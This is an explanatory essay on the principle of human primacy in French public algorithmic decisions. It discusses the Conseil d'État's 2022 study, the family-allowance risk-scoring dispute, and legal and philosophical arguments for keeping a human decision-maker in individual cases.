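# Human primacy and the human decision-maker in public algorithmic decisions

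## What is a public algorithmic decision, and where does the idea of human primacy come from?

A public algorithmic decision is a decision about a person for which a public authority relies on a computer system, either for advice or in place of a human decision-maker. French authorities use such systems to calculate income tax and social benefits, allocate university places and rank patients waiting for a donor heart. Human primacy is the principle that these systems must serve people and the general interest, under human supervision and responsibility. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, lists it first among seven principles in *Intelligence artificielle et action publique* (2022), a study requested by the Prime Minister.

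An algorithm can be simple. *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), a report by the Defender of Rights, the French institution that takes complaints about public services, uses the word for any finite, unambiguous series of steps that leads from inputs to a result. A spreadsheet that applies fixed criteria to work out whether someone qualifies for a benefit is an algorithm in this sense.

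### One application, three arrangements

Suppose a woman applies for a benefit open to everyone whose income is below a ceiling. In the oldest arrangement, an official handles her file alone. He reads the form, checks her payslips, compares her income with the ceiling and signs a letter that grants or refuses the benefit. That letter is an individual administrative decision, an act by which a public authority settles the legal position of one person, unlike the regulation that set the ceiling for everyone. The Conseil d'État points out that French law entitles her to the name, position and office address of the official in charge of her request, unless there are security reasons to withhold them.

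Once the official knows the income, the rules fix the outcome and he has no choice to make. Lawyers call this a bound decision. Suppose the same office also runs a hardship fund, from which it may help people whose circumstances warrant it. The official now has to weigh the woman's situation, and two conscientious officials could lawfully reach different answers. This legal room to weigh circumstances or choose between outcomes is called discretion. Many decisions fall between these two cases. For example, a planning official may have to judge whether a new building would harm the character of its surroundings, and the Conseil d'État asks in a footnote how anyone could build a model to decide that.

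In the second arrangement, called decision support, a system advises the official, who still takes the decision. Before he has formed a view, the software may fetch the woman's income from another database, mark her as eligible, or flag her file as probably containing an error. It may also warn him afterwards that the refusal he has drafted does not fit the figures. Newer tools can also write text. Since June 2023 the French state has been developing Albert, a generative AI system that helps officials look up regulations and answer enquiries from the public. The official may follow or depart from any of this help, and a departure from the system's recommendation is called an override.

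In the third arrangement, no official is involved. The woman fills in the form online, a program compares two numbers, and the letter goes out without anyone reading her file. A decision is fully automated when a system produces it without any real human involvement and it has a legal or similar effect on a person. This definition depends heavily on what counts as real involvement.

The Conseil d'État sees little difficulty in fully automating simple bound decisions of this kind. Automating the hardship fund is harder, because the authority must first put into code what its officials weigh. Doing so has two side effects. The first is an *effet de toise* (a *toise* is the rod doctors use to measure height), in which the system fits every applicant into predefined categories. If the code defines hardship as three months of unpaid rent, it will miss a woman who has borrowed from her sister to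 keep paying. The second is fossilisation, in which the system keeps applying the policy of the year it was built unless someone updates it.

How a system can fossilise depends on how people made it. In a rule-based system, which the Defender of Rights calls a closed algorithm, a person writes every instruction, such as to grant a benefit if income is below the ceiling. In a learning system, developers supply examples and a goal, and the program derives its own rules from the data. The Conseil d'État uses the textbook example of a program that learns to recognise cats from millions of pictures. In a benefits office, the examples would be old files, marked to show which ones turned out to contain errors. A rule-based system becomes outdated when nobody revises its parameters, whereas a learning system repeats the past practice it learned from. Learning systems are also more opaque. According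 to the Defender of Rights, even their designers can lose the ability to understand the logic behind a result, which makes it hard for an official who receives that result as advice to assess it.

Whether a system is rule-based or learning is independent of whether it advises or decides. For example, an agency can automate a decision entirely with a simple rule, or use a very complex model only for suggestions.

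Full automation was still rare when the Conseil d'État surveyed French public services for its 2022 study. Most of the AI systems it found supported decisions or handled side tasks such as translation. But the study counts a rule-based system as AI only if the system has some latitude in solving a complex problem, so the survey may well have left out plain calculations, such as the algorithm the French tax administration has used for decades to calculate income tax. By 2024 the Defender of Rights was reporting that growing numbers of individual decisions were partly or fully automated.

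Real offices do not always match one of the three arrangements. An authority can automate a single step, let the system handle routine files and send the serious ones to an official, or automate everything and have a person handle appeals. It can even be unclear which step counts as the decision. French family allowance funds give beneficiaries risk scores that influence whom the funds check for error and fraud. A check does not itself take away a benefit, but it may lead to a decision that does. The Defender of Rights asks what should follow when a fully automated stage like this proves decisive, and doubts that a legal test applied only to "the decision" covers it.

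### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Writers on AI often describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data and produces a result. The Conseil d'État cites three such positions from the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI.

A person *in the loop* takes part in every decision. In the benefits office, an official approves each letter before it goes out. A person *on the loop* monitors the system and can intervene, but the system issues letters without needing approval. The expert group also counts human intervention during the system's design as being on the loop. A person *in command*, or over the loop, supervises the system's overall activity and effects and decides whether, when and how to use it. For example, the head of the agency might adopt the system for the benefit with the ceiling but not for the hardship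 fund, and switch it off after a faulty update.

An authority can have people in the loop, on the loop and in command at once, or it can leave the first position empty. This makes a considerable difference to the applicant, because only a person in the loop is certain to see her file. Someone on the loop may study error rates and samples for years without seeing it, and someone in command deals with the system and rarely with individual cases. The Defender of Rights similarly distinguishes "individual" control, which concerns one decision, from "system" control, which people exercise when they design the system, while it runs, and when they test or audit it.

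The terms for human involvement are easy to confuse. The Conseil d'État notes that AI specialists more often use "human in the loop" to mean the people who assess a model's results during machine learning to improve it. In that sense, a supplier could truthfully advertise a human in the loop for a system that decides every application alone. The laws also use different terms. The French data protection act refers to "control", the EU's general data protection regulation to "human intervention", and the EU's AI Act of 2024 to "human oversight". The Defender of Rights uses these terms interchangeably, which hides a difference between overseeing a system and deciding cases. Human oversight means monitoring a system with the power to correct or stop it, and an authority can do that well even if nobody decides individual cases. An official may also sign every letter without having any say over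 the system that drafts the letters.

### The distrust of 1978

French unease about machine judgement is much older than today's machine-learning systems. In the 1970s the state planned SAFARI, a project to link several administrative files on named individuals. It never went into operation, but it led to the data protection act of 6 January 1978. The Tricot report of 1975, written in preparation for the act, warned against the belief that "the computer makes no mistakes". In its report on the bill, the Senate's law committee wanted to keep automated processes out of matters "where nuance, not to say delicacy, is often required".

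Article 2 of the act turned this distrust into a rule. No public or private decision that involved an appraisal of human conduct could have, as its sole basis, automated processing that gave a profile of the person or of his personality. The Defender of Rights describes the 1978 rule as a ban on fully automated individual decisions in public services generally, but the original wording, which the Conseil d'État quotes, is narrower. Read literally, it left alone a program that compares an income with a ceiling, since nobody's conduct or personality enters into that sum. What worried the legislators was a machine that judged people. (In 2018 Parliament opened fully automated decisions to the administration more widely, under conditions.)

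A 1981 case showed that the words "sole basis" left a gap. The GAMIN project involved systematically processing the compulsory health certificates from pregnancy and the first year of life to pick out children "at risk" for special attention from the maternal and child welfare services. Its model used 170 pieces of data. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, accepted that the profile was only one element in the decision and that the project did not directly breach Article 2, but still refused permission. It reasoned that the doctor who reviewed each case might not correct the model's uncertainties, and that too much confidence in the method would lead the services to neglect children the system had not selected, some of whom would need help.

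The CNIL's reasoning was striking for 1981 because it considered what doctors and services would probably do once they had the list, not just whether a doctor was formally involved. In the passage the Conseil d'État quotes, however, the CNIL bases its argument on the nature of the method and does not report how often doctors corrected the selection.

*Le numérique et les droits fondamentaux*, the Conseil d'État's annual study for 2014, lists misplaced trust in the results of algorithms among three dangers to people's freedoms. With GAMIN in mind, the Conseil d'État argued that a so-called support tool is in reality a decision system if officials take the measure it proposes in 99 per cent of cases. The figure was hypothetical. The test is also rough, because officials have good reason to follow a system that is nearly always right, as the Conseil d'État acknowledged eight years later. But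 after this warning, it was no longer enough to check that an official took part in the procedure. The Conseil d'État proposed that European law should confirm that human intervention has to be real, with official guidance on how to tell.

### The study of 2022 and its standing

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, describes the Conseil d'État as both the executive's highest legal adviser and the supreme court for administrative justice. It gives final rulings in disputes between people and public authorities, and in its advisory role it gives the government opinions and writes studies. The idea of human primacy comes from this advisory work.

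According to the English summary *Conseil d'Etat releases report on the deployment of AI systems*, Prime Minister Jean Castex commissioned the study on 24 June 2021, and it came out on 30 August 2022. The general assembly of the Conseil d'État had adopted it on 31 March 2022. The EU's AI Act was then still a proposal, and ChatGPT did not yet exist. The study's seven principles are human primacy, performance, fairness and non-discrimination, transparency, security against cyberattacks, environmental sustainability and strategic autonomy.

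The Conseil d'État's study presents human primacy as a way to earn the public's trust so that authorities can use more AI, rather than as a brake on automation. Its announcement in English, *Turning to artificial intelligence for better public service*, calls for a "resolutely proactive" policy of using AI in public services. The Conseil d'État is also mildly critical of the legacy of 1978. It argues that French data protection law grew up in the wake of SAFARI, and that people have since regarded files on individuals as a necessary evil, when they are an ordinary need that calls for rules. Human primacy is meant to address the danger that "the human will lose control by abdicating responsibility", rather than the more dramatic one of a machine seizing power.

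The study is not law, so it gives the woman with the benefit application no new right. If she contests a refusal, she has to rely on the statutes and principles that already bind the authority. The study does not bind the judges of the Conseil d'État either, although a text from the country's highest administrative court will surely carry some weight with officials and lawyers. The Conseil d'État wanted a few essential requirements to have full legal force, but it recommended guidelines for the rest because it feared that a general statute on public AI would be too rigid and soon out of date. The government decides whether such advice has any effect. After the 2014 study, a member of parliament, Philippe Le Ray, had to ask ministers in *Question écrite n° 67500* what they intended to do about the proposal that human intervention be real.

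## What does human primacy demand of a public authority?

Human primacy is first of all a duty on people. As the Conseil d'État defines it, someone must ensure that an AI system benefits human beings, vouch that it works properly and answer for the consequences when it malfunctions. However sophisticated the system, it remains part of the public service that uses it, and the service and its officials stay responsible for it.

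The Conseil d'État draws four demands from this definition. A system must bring a human benefit, people must supervise it, the authority must not become irreversibly dependent on it, and its errors must count as human errors. Only part of this is law. An authority should try to follow the rest in proportion to the risks, and may have to trade one demand off against another.

### Human benefit

An authority must be able to show that it chose and set up a system to benefit the community. The system must serve a proven purpose of general interest, and its interference with fundamental rights must be proportionate to the benefit the authority expects. Suppose the benefits office wanted a program to read the applicant's bank statements every month. Preventing wrong payments is in the general interest. But if the office could find almost all the same errors by checking her payslips, it would gain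 little from the statements while learning a great deal about her private life. European proportionality tests usually also require that no milder measure would achieve the same result, and here checking the payslips would.

The Conseil d'État preferred this case-by-case weighing to a list of banned uses like the one in the draft AI Act. It thought that data protection law probably already ruled out "social scoring", and more broadly than the draft did, because it also covers systems that use no AI. It also opposed completely banning real-time facial recognition in public places, because the police might need it to find an abducted child. The final AI Act kept the list, with narrow exceptions for cases of that kind. The weakness of case-by-case weighing is that the authority that wants the system does the weighing first, and a judge reviews it only if somebody sues.

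The duty also covers people who never deal with the authority. Many learning systems need workers to label their examples. The Conseil d'État describes chains of subcontractors that can end with low-skilled workers abroad, who repeat one task in conditions that may endanger their health. French law requires large companies to watch for such abuses among their suppliers, but this duty of vigilance does not apply to public administrations. The Conseil d'État still expects them to choose suppliers carefully and strictly limit subcontracting. It also suggests using France's diplomatic network to get the competent authorities to make unannounced inspections.

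Finally, an authority should consider how automation affects people in the long run. The Conseil d'État worries that people who lack the time or interest to question a technology will give in to it, and that the gap will widen between those who understand the rules governing their daily lives and those who do not. It therefore wants users to have a say in choosing a system and, above all, in monitoring it. This is the vaguest part of the demand because, although an authority can count wrong payments, it is hard to see how it could prove that it has preserved people's capacity to act.

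### A test case: the family-benefits score

The risk scores of the French family allowance funds show how much the test of purpose and proportion leaves undecided. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026) reports that the national fund, Cnaf, analyses the data of more than 32 million people and calculates more than 13 million scores every month. The model searches for files with a high risk of overpayment of more than €600 over six months, and a human controller then decides whether to open a check, according to *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles* (Clubic, 2026).

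In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net, asked the Conseil d'État, this time as a court, to annul Cnaf's tacit refusal to stop the scoring. Ten more joined them in January 2026. The claimants argue that the scoring breaches data protection law and is discriminatory. In a later brief, they also argue that targeting single-parent families is direct sex discrimination.

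The score's purpose is fairly easy to defend. Cnaf pays out more than €108 billion a year. According to Génération-NT's article *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations*, it presents the score as an aid for finding errors in declarations, especially large and repeated overpayments. Recipients have an interest in this too, because an error that goes unnoticed for two years can leave them with a heavy debt.

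The expected gain is harder to establish. Cnaf reports that the funds carried out 29.2 million checks in 2025 and detected more than €508.8 million of fraud, up from €449.2 million in 2024. But these totals cover every kind of check, and in 2024 the score selected less than 1 per cent of 31.5 million checks, or at most about 315,000. The test depends on how much more the funds recover from checks selected by the score than from the same number selected in another way, which cannot be worked out from the totals.

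The program processes the data of every household it scores, including those that never face a check, although Cnaf can point to that 1 per cent as a sign that the intrusion is small. A check can also have serious consequences. Génération-NT lists home visits, requests for personal documents, questions to neighbours and the suspension of benefits among them.

The burden also falls unevenly. Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi* reports Cnaf's own figures for 2024, as cited by La Quadrature du Net. Recipients of the minimum-income benefit, the RSA, made up 13 per cent of beneficiaries but 51 per cent of the checks that came from scoring. Single-parent families made up 16 per cent of beneficiaries and 49 per cent of these checks. Households whose head was unemployed made up 10 per cent of beneficiaries and 22 per cent of these checks.

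Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* sets out Cnaf's explanation. The RSA and the in-work benefit, the *prime d'activité*, depend on income that recipients declare every quarter, and frequent declarations of changing income produce more errors, honest or not. Without these variables, Cnaf argues, the model would miss the situations where errors are most common. The argument is serious, and the uneven figures do not refute it, since any fund looking for overpayments will look hardest at the benefits where they occur. But it means that poor people face more checks because the state has given them a benefit that is easier to get wrong. The Defender of Rights, in an unpublished opinion quoted by Génération-NT, found that a "presumption of indirect discrimination" seemed established. Cnaf can still try to rebut that presumption by justifying the difference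 in treatment.

Learning from old checks creates a further problem. The model in use until January 2026 drew on data from 2015 to 2017. The Conseil d'État warned in its 2022 study that a system for directing checks may confirm existing categories of fraudsters by flagging the people inspectors caught before. If the funds had always checked single mothers more closely, they would also have found more errors among them, and those findings would lead the model to keep selecting them for checks.

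Cnaf might achieve its purpose with less intrusion by choosing files at random. According to a Cnaf note, participants in a November 2025 discussion in its ethics working group recalled that the Council of Europe had been urging authorities since 2017 to abandon targeting models, which would mean random selection or at least a very rigorous justification for targeting. They thought Cnaf would find it hard to avoid a debate on random checks. Random selection spreads the burden evenly and avoids scoring millions of households. But if the score has any predictive value, random selection finds fewer overpayments per check, so the funds would have to check more people who had made no mistake to recover the same amount. Even a modest random sample would be useful, because it would provide the missing comparison with targeted checks.

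Another alternative is to prevent the errors. Since March 2025, recipients of the RSA and the in-work benefit have received their quarterly declarations already filled in. If pre-filling works as intended, Cnaf's main reason for giving these benefits extra weight should weaken.

During the dispute, Cnaf introduced a new model at the start of 2026 and set up an ethics committee that includes associations of benefit users. It has published the new model's source code but not the training data. The new model leaves out nationality, sex and exact address. It also leaves out disability benefits, but only because their link with overpayments proved too weak. Receipt of the RSA still raises the score. The claimants say that an internal Cnaf study of 2025 acknowledged discriminatory effects. In observations from early 2026, La Quadrature du Net and the other claimants add that this study covered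 both the old and new models.

An authority that must be able to demonstrate the benefit of its system can hardly do so while keeping the system secret. Cnaf first refused to release any code because it feared this would harm the fight against fraud. In 2023 it handed over two old versions with some criteria blacked out, a lawyer for La Quadrature du Net told Viva Magazine in *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*. La Quadrature du Net's simulations with these versions showed the score rising as a household accumulated signs of poverty. When the claimants filed their observations in 2026, they were still waiting for the code of the 2018 model, which was in use at the time of the refusal they are challenging.

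The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. They expected a public hearing in spring 2026, and on 27 February Clubic still described the case as ongoing. It is unclear whether a hearing or a ruling has followed. On the published evidence, Cnaf has a strong case for the score's purpose, but a much weaker one for what the score adds and why a milder measure would not be enough.

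### Does a public purpose justify more intrusion?

The Conseil d'État argues that a system for a public service deserves different treatment from a commercial one, because it serves the general interest and usually a constitutional requirement as well, such as the proper use of public money. This gives the system a "particular legitimacy" that can justify a stronger interference with rights. The argument would help an authority in Cnaf's position.

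This argument is partly right. Proportionality compares an interference with what it achieves, and finding an abducted child justifies more interference than selling shoes does. But that comparison already includes the purpose, so giving an authority extra credit for being public counts the same consideration twice. The proper use of public money is also a very broad reason, since it would support almost any system that saves an office money.

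Critics of this view start from the state's power and people's inability to go elsewhere. Someone who dislikes the way her insurer scores her can look for another insurer, but she cannot apply to a different state for minimum-income benefit. In discussing performance, its second principle, the Conseil d'État notes that dissatisfied users of a public service have no competitor to go to, and concludes that good performance matters all the more. It does not apply this point to intrusion, where it seems at least as relevant.

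La Quadrature du Net's *France Travail déploie un outil de profilage algorithmique* (2026) describes a newer example. France Travail, the national employment agency, is testing a model, trained on 60,000 past checks, that picks out jobseekers who may not be looking hard enough for work. Since 1 January 2026, everyone on the RSA has had to register with the agency. If France Travail extends the model to everyone registered, it could profile more than six million people a month, and people on the RSA could not avoid this by choosing not to register.

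La Quadrature du Net objects that such scoring turns the political choice of whom to check into a technical one, which directors no longer have to defend in their own name. France Travail replies that the model removes preconceptions and selects files by objective criteria. But Clubic reports that the first version selected people with the lowest incomes more often, and that the agency removed a wage variable and rebalanced the selection. The correction counts in the agency's favour, because an individual inspector's prejudice would have been harder to detect and remove. It also supports the critics, because someone had to decide how many poor people the list could acceptably include.

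EU law gives some support to both sides. The General Data Protection Regulation lets public authorities process data for a task in the public interest without asking for consent. But according to its recitals, it is doubtful that people can freely consent when an authority has so much more power than they do. The AI Act also requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems, a duty that most private firms do not have. A public purpose can therefore justify processing to which nobody has agreed, which seems a good reason to ask the authority for more proof rather than less.

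### Supervision

Hardly anyone in the debate on AI ethics disputes that people should supervise AI systems. Following the draft AI Act, the Conseil d'État says that supervisors of a high-risk system must understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its results correctly, notice anomalies and be able to switch it off.

It is much less clear how people and machines should divide the work. The Conseil d'État rejects the "simple equation" that more human involvement means more protection. In some tasks, such as finding disease in radiological images or matching faces, machines increasingly outperform people, so an official who corrects the machine may add errors. Human involvement can also give the public false assurance, for example when the official has no time to assess the case.

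The Conseil d'État therefore asks an authority to decide first whether to hand a task to a machine at all, and then what part people will play in the particular system. The right answers depend on the service.

The demand for supervision does not guarantee an individual official the power to override a system. Under the draft AI Act, users of a high-risk system had to be able to disregard its output. The Conseil d'État treats whether each official may do so as a separate question, which it leaves to the authority as a matter of internal organisation. An authority could thus monitor its system closely and still forbid a benefits official to override it, though it would then be difficult to call the decision the official's own.

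### Non-dependence

An authority that has automated a service needs a plan for when the system fails. The Conseil d'État asks for a continuity plan that sets out how officials would keep delivering the service during a short or long breakdown, with backup tools if necessary. The authority should also prepare for the whole project failing or becoming obsolete, and plan how to return, even gradually, to working without it. This is hard because officials can lose the skills they would need, a danger the Conseil d'État compares with the effect of spellcheckers on people's spelling. After ten years of leaving all its calculations to a program, a benefits office may have no staff who can do them.

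French law covers a little of this in a 2016 statute on digital matters, which requires administrations to preserve the "independence" of their information systems. The Conseil d'État finds the term unclear and reads it to mean that software should not make users dependent on its particular features.

The Conseil d'État also wants people to be able to reach a human being who can solve their particular problem, even when the system serving them is working normally. It gives the example of a user whose internet connection has failed and whom the service advises to consult its online help. The existing right to know the name of the official in charge may not help, because it is doubtful that this right applies when a system handles a case entirely alone.

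The Conseil d'État suggests that Parliament could create a limited right to human assistance wherever an online procedure is compulsory. A person would have to show an objective need, such as being unable to use a computer. The authority could penalise abuse, and nobody could insist on being helped at a physical counter. These limits protect the savings that led the authority to automate, but they also require people who already struggle with the procedure to prove it.

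### Machine error as human error

The Conseil d'État observes that people forgive human mistakes but expect machines to make none. It doubts that French society would accept self-driving cars even if they killed thirty times fewer people than human drivers, who cause more than 3,000 deaths a year. It considers this attitude partly irrational and argues that, for the same task, nobody should demand more reliability from a machine than from a person.

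This argument is incomplete for public decisions. An official who misreads payslips harms the people whose files he handles, and a colleague may notice. If a programmer enters the wrong income ceiling, the system can refuse thousands of applicants in one night, each of whom may think the problem is in her own file. Two methods with the same average error rate can therefore do very different amounts of damage before anyone corrects the error, which is a sound reason to test the automated one more strictly.

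The other half of the demand is easier to accept. A system has no will, so the Conseil d'État attributes any damage it causes to the people who built or used it, even if they acted competently and in good faith. It hopes this will make the public calmer about malfunctions, and it wants an injured person to be able to hold someone liable. But that someone may be an organisation. A court can order an agency to pay compensation without anyone learning who chose the criteria, and La Quadrature du Net's complaint that directors no longer have to answer for their policies would still stand.

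### Which statements of principle bind anyone?

Several European texts make similar demands. The voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published by the European Commission's expert group in 2019, put "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements. Under this heading, they call for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights, enabling users to make informed choices about it, and ensuring human oversight. As a rule of thumb, they add, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

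The European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles, which the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council signed in December 2022, carries more political weight. Its signatories commit to enabling human supervision of all algorithmic outcomes that affect people's safety and fundamental rights. But the declaration does not change any legal rules, and nobody can win a case on it alone.

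The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is a treaty that opened for signature in 2024 and binds the parties that ratify it once it is in force. It covers public authorities and private bodies acting on their behalf, and requires measures on human dignity, oversight, remedies and risk assessment. States have wide latitude in how they implement these obligations, so a person will usually have to rely on the resulting national law.

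A French authority today is bound mainly by more ordinary rules than human primacy. Data protection law requires it to have a legitimate purpose and to use only the personal data needed for that purpose, while the AI Act sets standards of human oversight for high-risk systems. These rules overlap with much of what the Conseil d'État asks for under human benefit and supervision. They do not oblige an authority to look after the workers who label its data or to protect the public's long-term capacity to act, so on those points human primacy is still only advice.

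## Why should a person decide, if a system might decide better?

Human primacy requires people to supervise a public system and answer for it, but it leaves open whether a person must decide each case. Anyone who wants an official to decide therefore needs a further argument, and lawyers and philosophers have offered several.

Two decisions are useful for testing them. One is about the benefit with the income ceiling, and the other is about a building permit. A man wants to build a flat-roofed timber house in a street of old stone cottages, and the planning office may refuse if the house would harm the character of the neighbourhood.

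How much human involvement an argument supports also matters. An authority could have an official decide every application. It could let a system decide and have an official review the result when an applicant asks. Or it could involve people only in designing the rules and answering for their effects. Writers who want an official to decide every case sometimes give reasons that justify no more than review on request, or human responsibility for the rules.

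### What would make a decision better?

The benefit decision has a correct answer, so anyone who knows the woman's income can check whether a program got it right.

Nobody can check the permit in this way. In a footnote, the Conseil d'État says that accuracy is simple to measure when there is an indisputable truth, but that measuring it becomes "dizzying" when people disagree about what is socially or morally right. Suppose developers trained a learning system on ten years of permit decisions and found that it agreed with the officials in 95 per cent of test cases. This would show that the system predicts officials' decisions well, but it would not settle whether those decisions were right.

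Even where there is a correct answer, some mistakes are worse than others. The Conseil d'État thinks it better to pay a benefit wrongly than to withhold it wrongly. Suppose that in 1,000 files an official wrongly pays 30 people who are just over the ceiling and wrongly refuses 10 who qualify, while a system wrongly refuses 25 who qualify and makes no other mistakes. The system is more accurate, with 25 mistakes to the official's 40, but it leaves 15 more people without money they are entitled to.

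### The unusual case

Individual justice is the idea that an authority should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this idea. Rule-based systems generalise through fixed categories, and learning systems generalise from past cases. If an authority owes people more than a generalisation, a person has to examine each case. Otherwise, the authority risks forcing people into fixed categories and freezing past practice, the two dangers the Conseil d'État warned about.

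Smuha (2024), in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, gives an example from Belgian migration law, which lets migrants already in Belgium apply for a residence permit if "exceptional circumstances" justify it. The legislators left the term open so that officials could accept circumstances nobody had foreseen. A programmer automating this decision would have to list the circumstances or choose data to stand in for them, and could include only what she had thought of.

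Two American cases show the practical danger. In 2006 Indiana launched a plan to automate eligibility checks for several welfare programmes, including food stamps. The process treated any deviation from its steps, even a missed phone call from a caseworker, as a refusal to cooperate, and people lost their eligibility. In Idaho, a formula for setting disabled adults' care budgets cut one type of budget by $8,095 if the person had an additional neurological impairment and by $5,715 if they needed help with eating, although any caseworker would have known that these people needed more money.

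The Idaho case is a stronger argument for testing than for human decision-makers. The formula failed probably because some of its inputs overlapped so much that it could not separate their effects, and competent testing should have exposed the absurd results. Indiana is better evidence for human decision-makers, because much of the harm came from inflexible rules, and a caseworker with the power to excuse a missed call could have prevented it.

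However, human officials can be just as inflexible. Smuha also describes how people at the Dutch tax authority chose to interpret the law on childcare allowance. Under their interpretation, parents who could not prove some of their hours or costs had to repay the whole year's allowance, even if they had acted in good faith. In another of her examples, an authority refused protection to someone fleeing an armed conflict because of a single ratio, the number of casualties divided by the population of the area. The authority had not used an algorithm, but the EU's Court of Justice still had to warn against deciding such cases by numbers alone.

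Officials also generalise, because experience largely consists of generalising. When they make exceptions, they may make them unevenly, which Binns discusses as a challenge to his own position. An official may grant an exception to an applicant who explains her situation well but refuse one to an applicant with the same problem who writes two confused lines. A program can check a decision for consistency with all the earlier ones. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, points out in his lecture *AI and Public Law* (2025) that no official could do this in areas such as immigration or welfare.

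Individual justice therefore requires an official with the time and power to depart from the usual outcome, but not every case necessarily needs one. For the benefit, the legislators deliberately made everything except income irrelevant, so unusual cases will mostly concern the facts, for example if the program counts a loan from the woman's sister as income. An official who can find out what went wrong could correct that on request. Hardly any permit cases are routine, because each house's surroundings are different, so a person has to look at every application from the start.

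### A judge who could stand in your place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give a reason for human judgement that would hold even if the system never made a mistake. They start from the equality of citizens in a democracy. One citizen may judge another, they argue, because the roles could be reversed. The person judging is subject to the same law and could later be judged under it. A machine cannot go to prison or lose its home, so it cannot trade places with the people it judges.

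The argument explains why people might object to a machine verdict they accept as correct, which considerations of accuracy leave out. But it is easier to apply to a jury than to a public office. An official with a permanent post and a good salary is unlikely ever to need minimum-income benefit, so the roles of official and applicant are hardly reversible in practice, even though they are in law. If reversibility in law is enough, the people who wrote the eligibility rules might also meet the condition, because they too could lose their income and have to apply.

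Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that what matters is who exercises judgement in the particular case. That answer works for the permit, because the planning official may one day want to extend her own house, and a colleague would then have to decide whether the extension suits the street. It hardly works for the benefit, because once the income is known nobody exercises any judgement. In that case, role reversal seems to require only that the people who set the ceiling are also subject to it.

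### Empathy and the reserve of humanity

Juli Ponce Solé, a professor of administrative law in Barcelona, wants the law to keep some decisions for human beings, in what he calls a "reserve of humanity". He argues that when the law gives an authority discretion, it also obliges the authority to weigh the relevant facts and interests with due care, as part of people's right to good administration. In his view, this takes empathy, the ability to grasp what a decision will mean for the person affected. He concludes that machines must not exercise discretion alone because they lack empathy, although they may help an official exercise it. Bound decisions, in which the law dictates the outcome, fall outside the reserve. Some countries have since put similar limits into statute.

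Sales reaches a similar view from English law. He quotes the legal scholar Matthew Groves, who calls empathy, decency and open-mindedness "human responses" that the law turns into requirements of fairness. A hearing gives the authority information and also gives the applicant the experience of being listened to by another person. Sales wants officials to stay in the loop as "safety-valves" who can produce a fair result in individual cases, especially in welfare and social housing.

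Critics can reply that empathy is not distributed fairly, because people tend to feel more for those who resemble them. An official who sympathizes with one applicant for the hardship fund may help her at the expense of another whose letter did not move him. Many officials also never meet the applicants. If a planning official decides from drawings and a form, it is unclear how much empathy the authority would lose by using a system.

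A system can also imitate empathy. A language model can ask the man about his roof and write him a courteous refusal. In an earlier lecture, *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025), Sales warned that chatbots can give an illusion of responsiveness while nobody is overseeing or thinking about the case. Ponce Solé's argument therefore has to rest on someone actually caring about the outcome, which is much harder to check than whether a letter is courteous.

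The boundary of the reserve is a more practical problem. Authorities often write guidelines for using their discretion, and English courts increasingly accept such policies because they make decisions predictable. The managers of the hardship fund might decide that three months of unpaid rent normally justifies a grant of €500. A program could then decide most applications, even though the law still describes the power as discretionary. English law allows such a policy only if the authority remains willing to listen to someone who asks for an exception. If the same rule applied to automation, the system would handle the routine grants and an official would handle the rest. This would leave less to officials than Ponce Solé wants, but it would protect the part of discretion for which empathy matters most.

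### Reasons, and who stands behind them

An authority that refuses someone a benefit or a permit should be able to tell her why, so that she can understand and contest the refusal. Machine-learning systems are opaque, which often makes it difficult to give reasons for their decisions. On this argument, a human decision-maker is needed to supply them.

For the benefit, this argument favours letting a program decide, because a program can print a complete reason on every letter, such as "Your income was €1,240 and the ceiling is €1,200". Decisions are hard to explain when the system is opaque, and an authority can avoid that by choosing a system that people can follow.

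Human reasons are not fully transparent either. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) discusses the opacity of human minds alongside that of machines. An official may refuse the flat roof because he dislikes modern houses, then give a plausible written justification about the skyline. The law offers some protection against this. Sales notes that English courts are reluctant to accept new reasons from an authority after someone has challenged its decision. But the courts can check the written reasons only against the file, not against what the official was thinking.

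Generative AI complicates the argument further, because it can write the reasons itself. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) examines Nevada's plan to use such a tool to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. The tool analyses hearing transcripts and evidence and recommends a decision. A human referee signs the decision if he agrees with it. If he disagrees, he revises it and the agency investigates the discrepancy.

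The applicant in Nevada gets reasons and a human signature. If the reasons are only meant to give her a text she can contest, the tool may do this well, perhaps better than a tired referee. But if the reasons are also supposed to have persuaded the person who decides, five minutes with a contested file is very little time. The investigation gives the referee a further motive to agree. Reason-giving therefore supports a human decision-maker only if that person does the reasoning, and a signature does not prove that they did.

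### Respect for the person judged

Sales objects that a system which treats past behaviour as the best guide to the future ignores people's ability to break their habits. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, makes a similar point about the scores courts and prisons use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Parental neglect and experiences of domestic violence can raise a person's score, so the system may treat him as destined for crime because of what others did to him.

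Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, concludes that making such predictions fairer or more accurate will not remove the objection. She starts from a right to be treated as an individual and from negative retributivism, the theory that nobody may be punished more than their own conduct deserves. On this view, what other people with a similar history went on to do has no bearing on what a person deserves. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, likewise contrasts insights about populations with the law's traditional effort to evaluate the individual.

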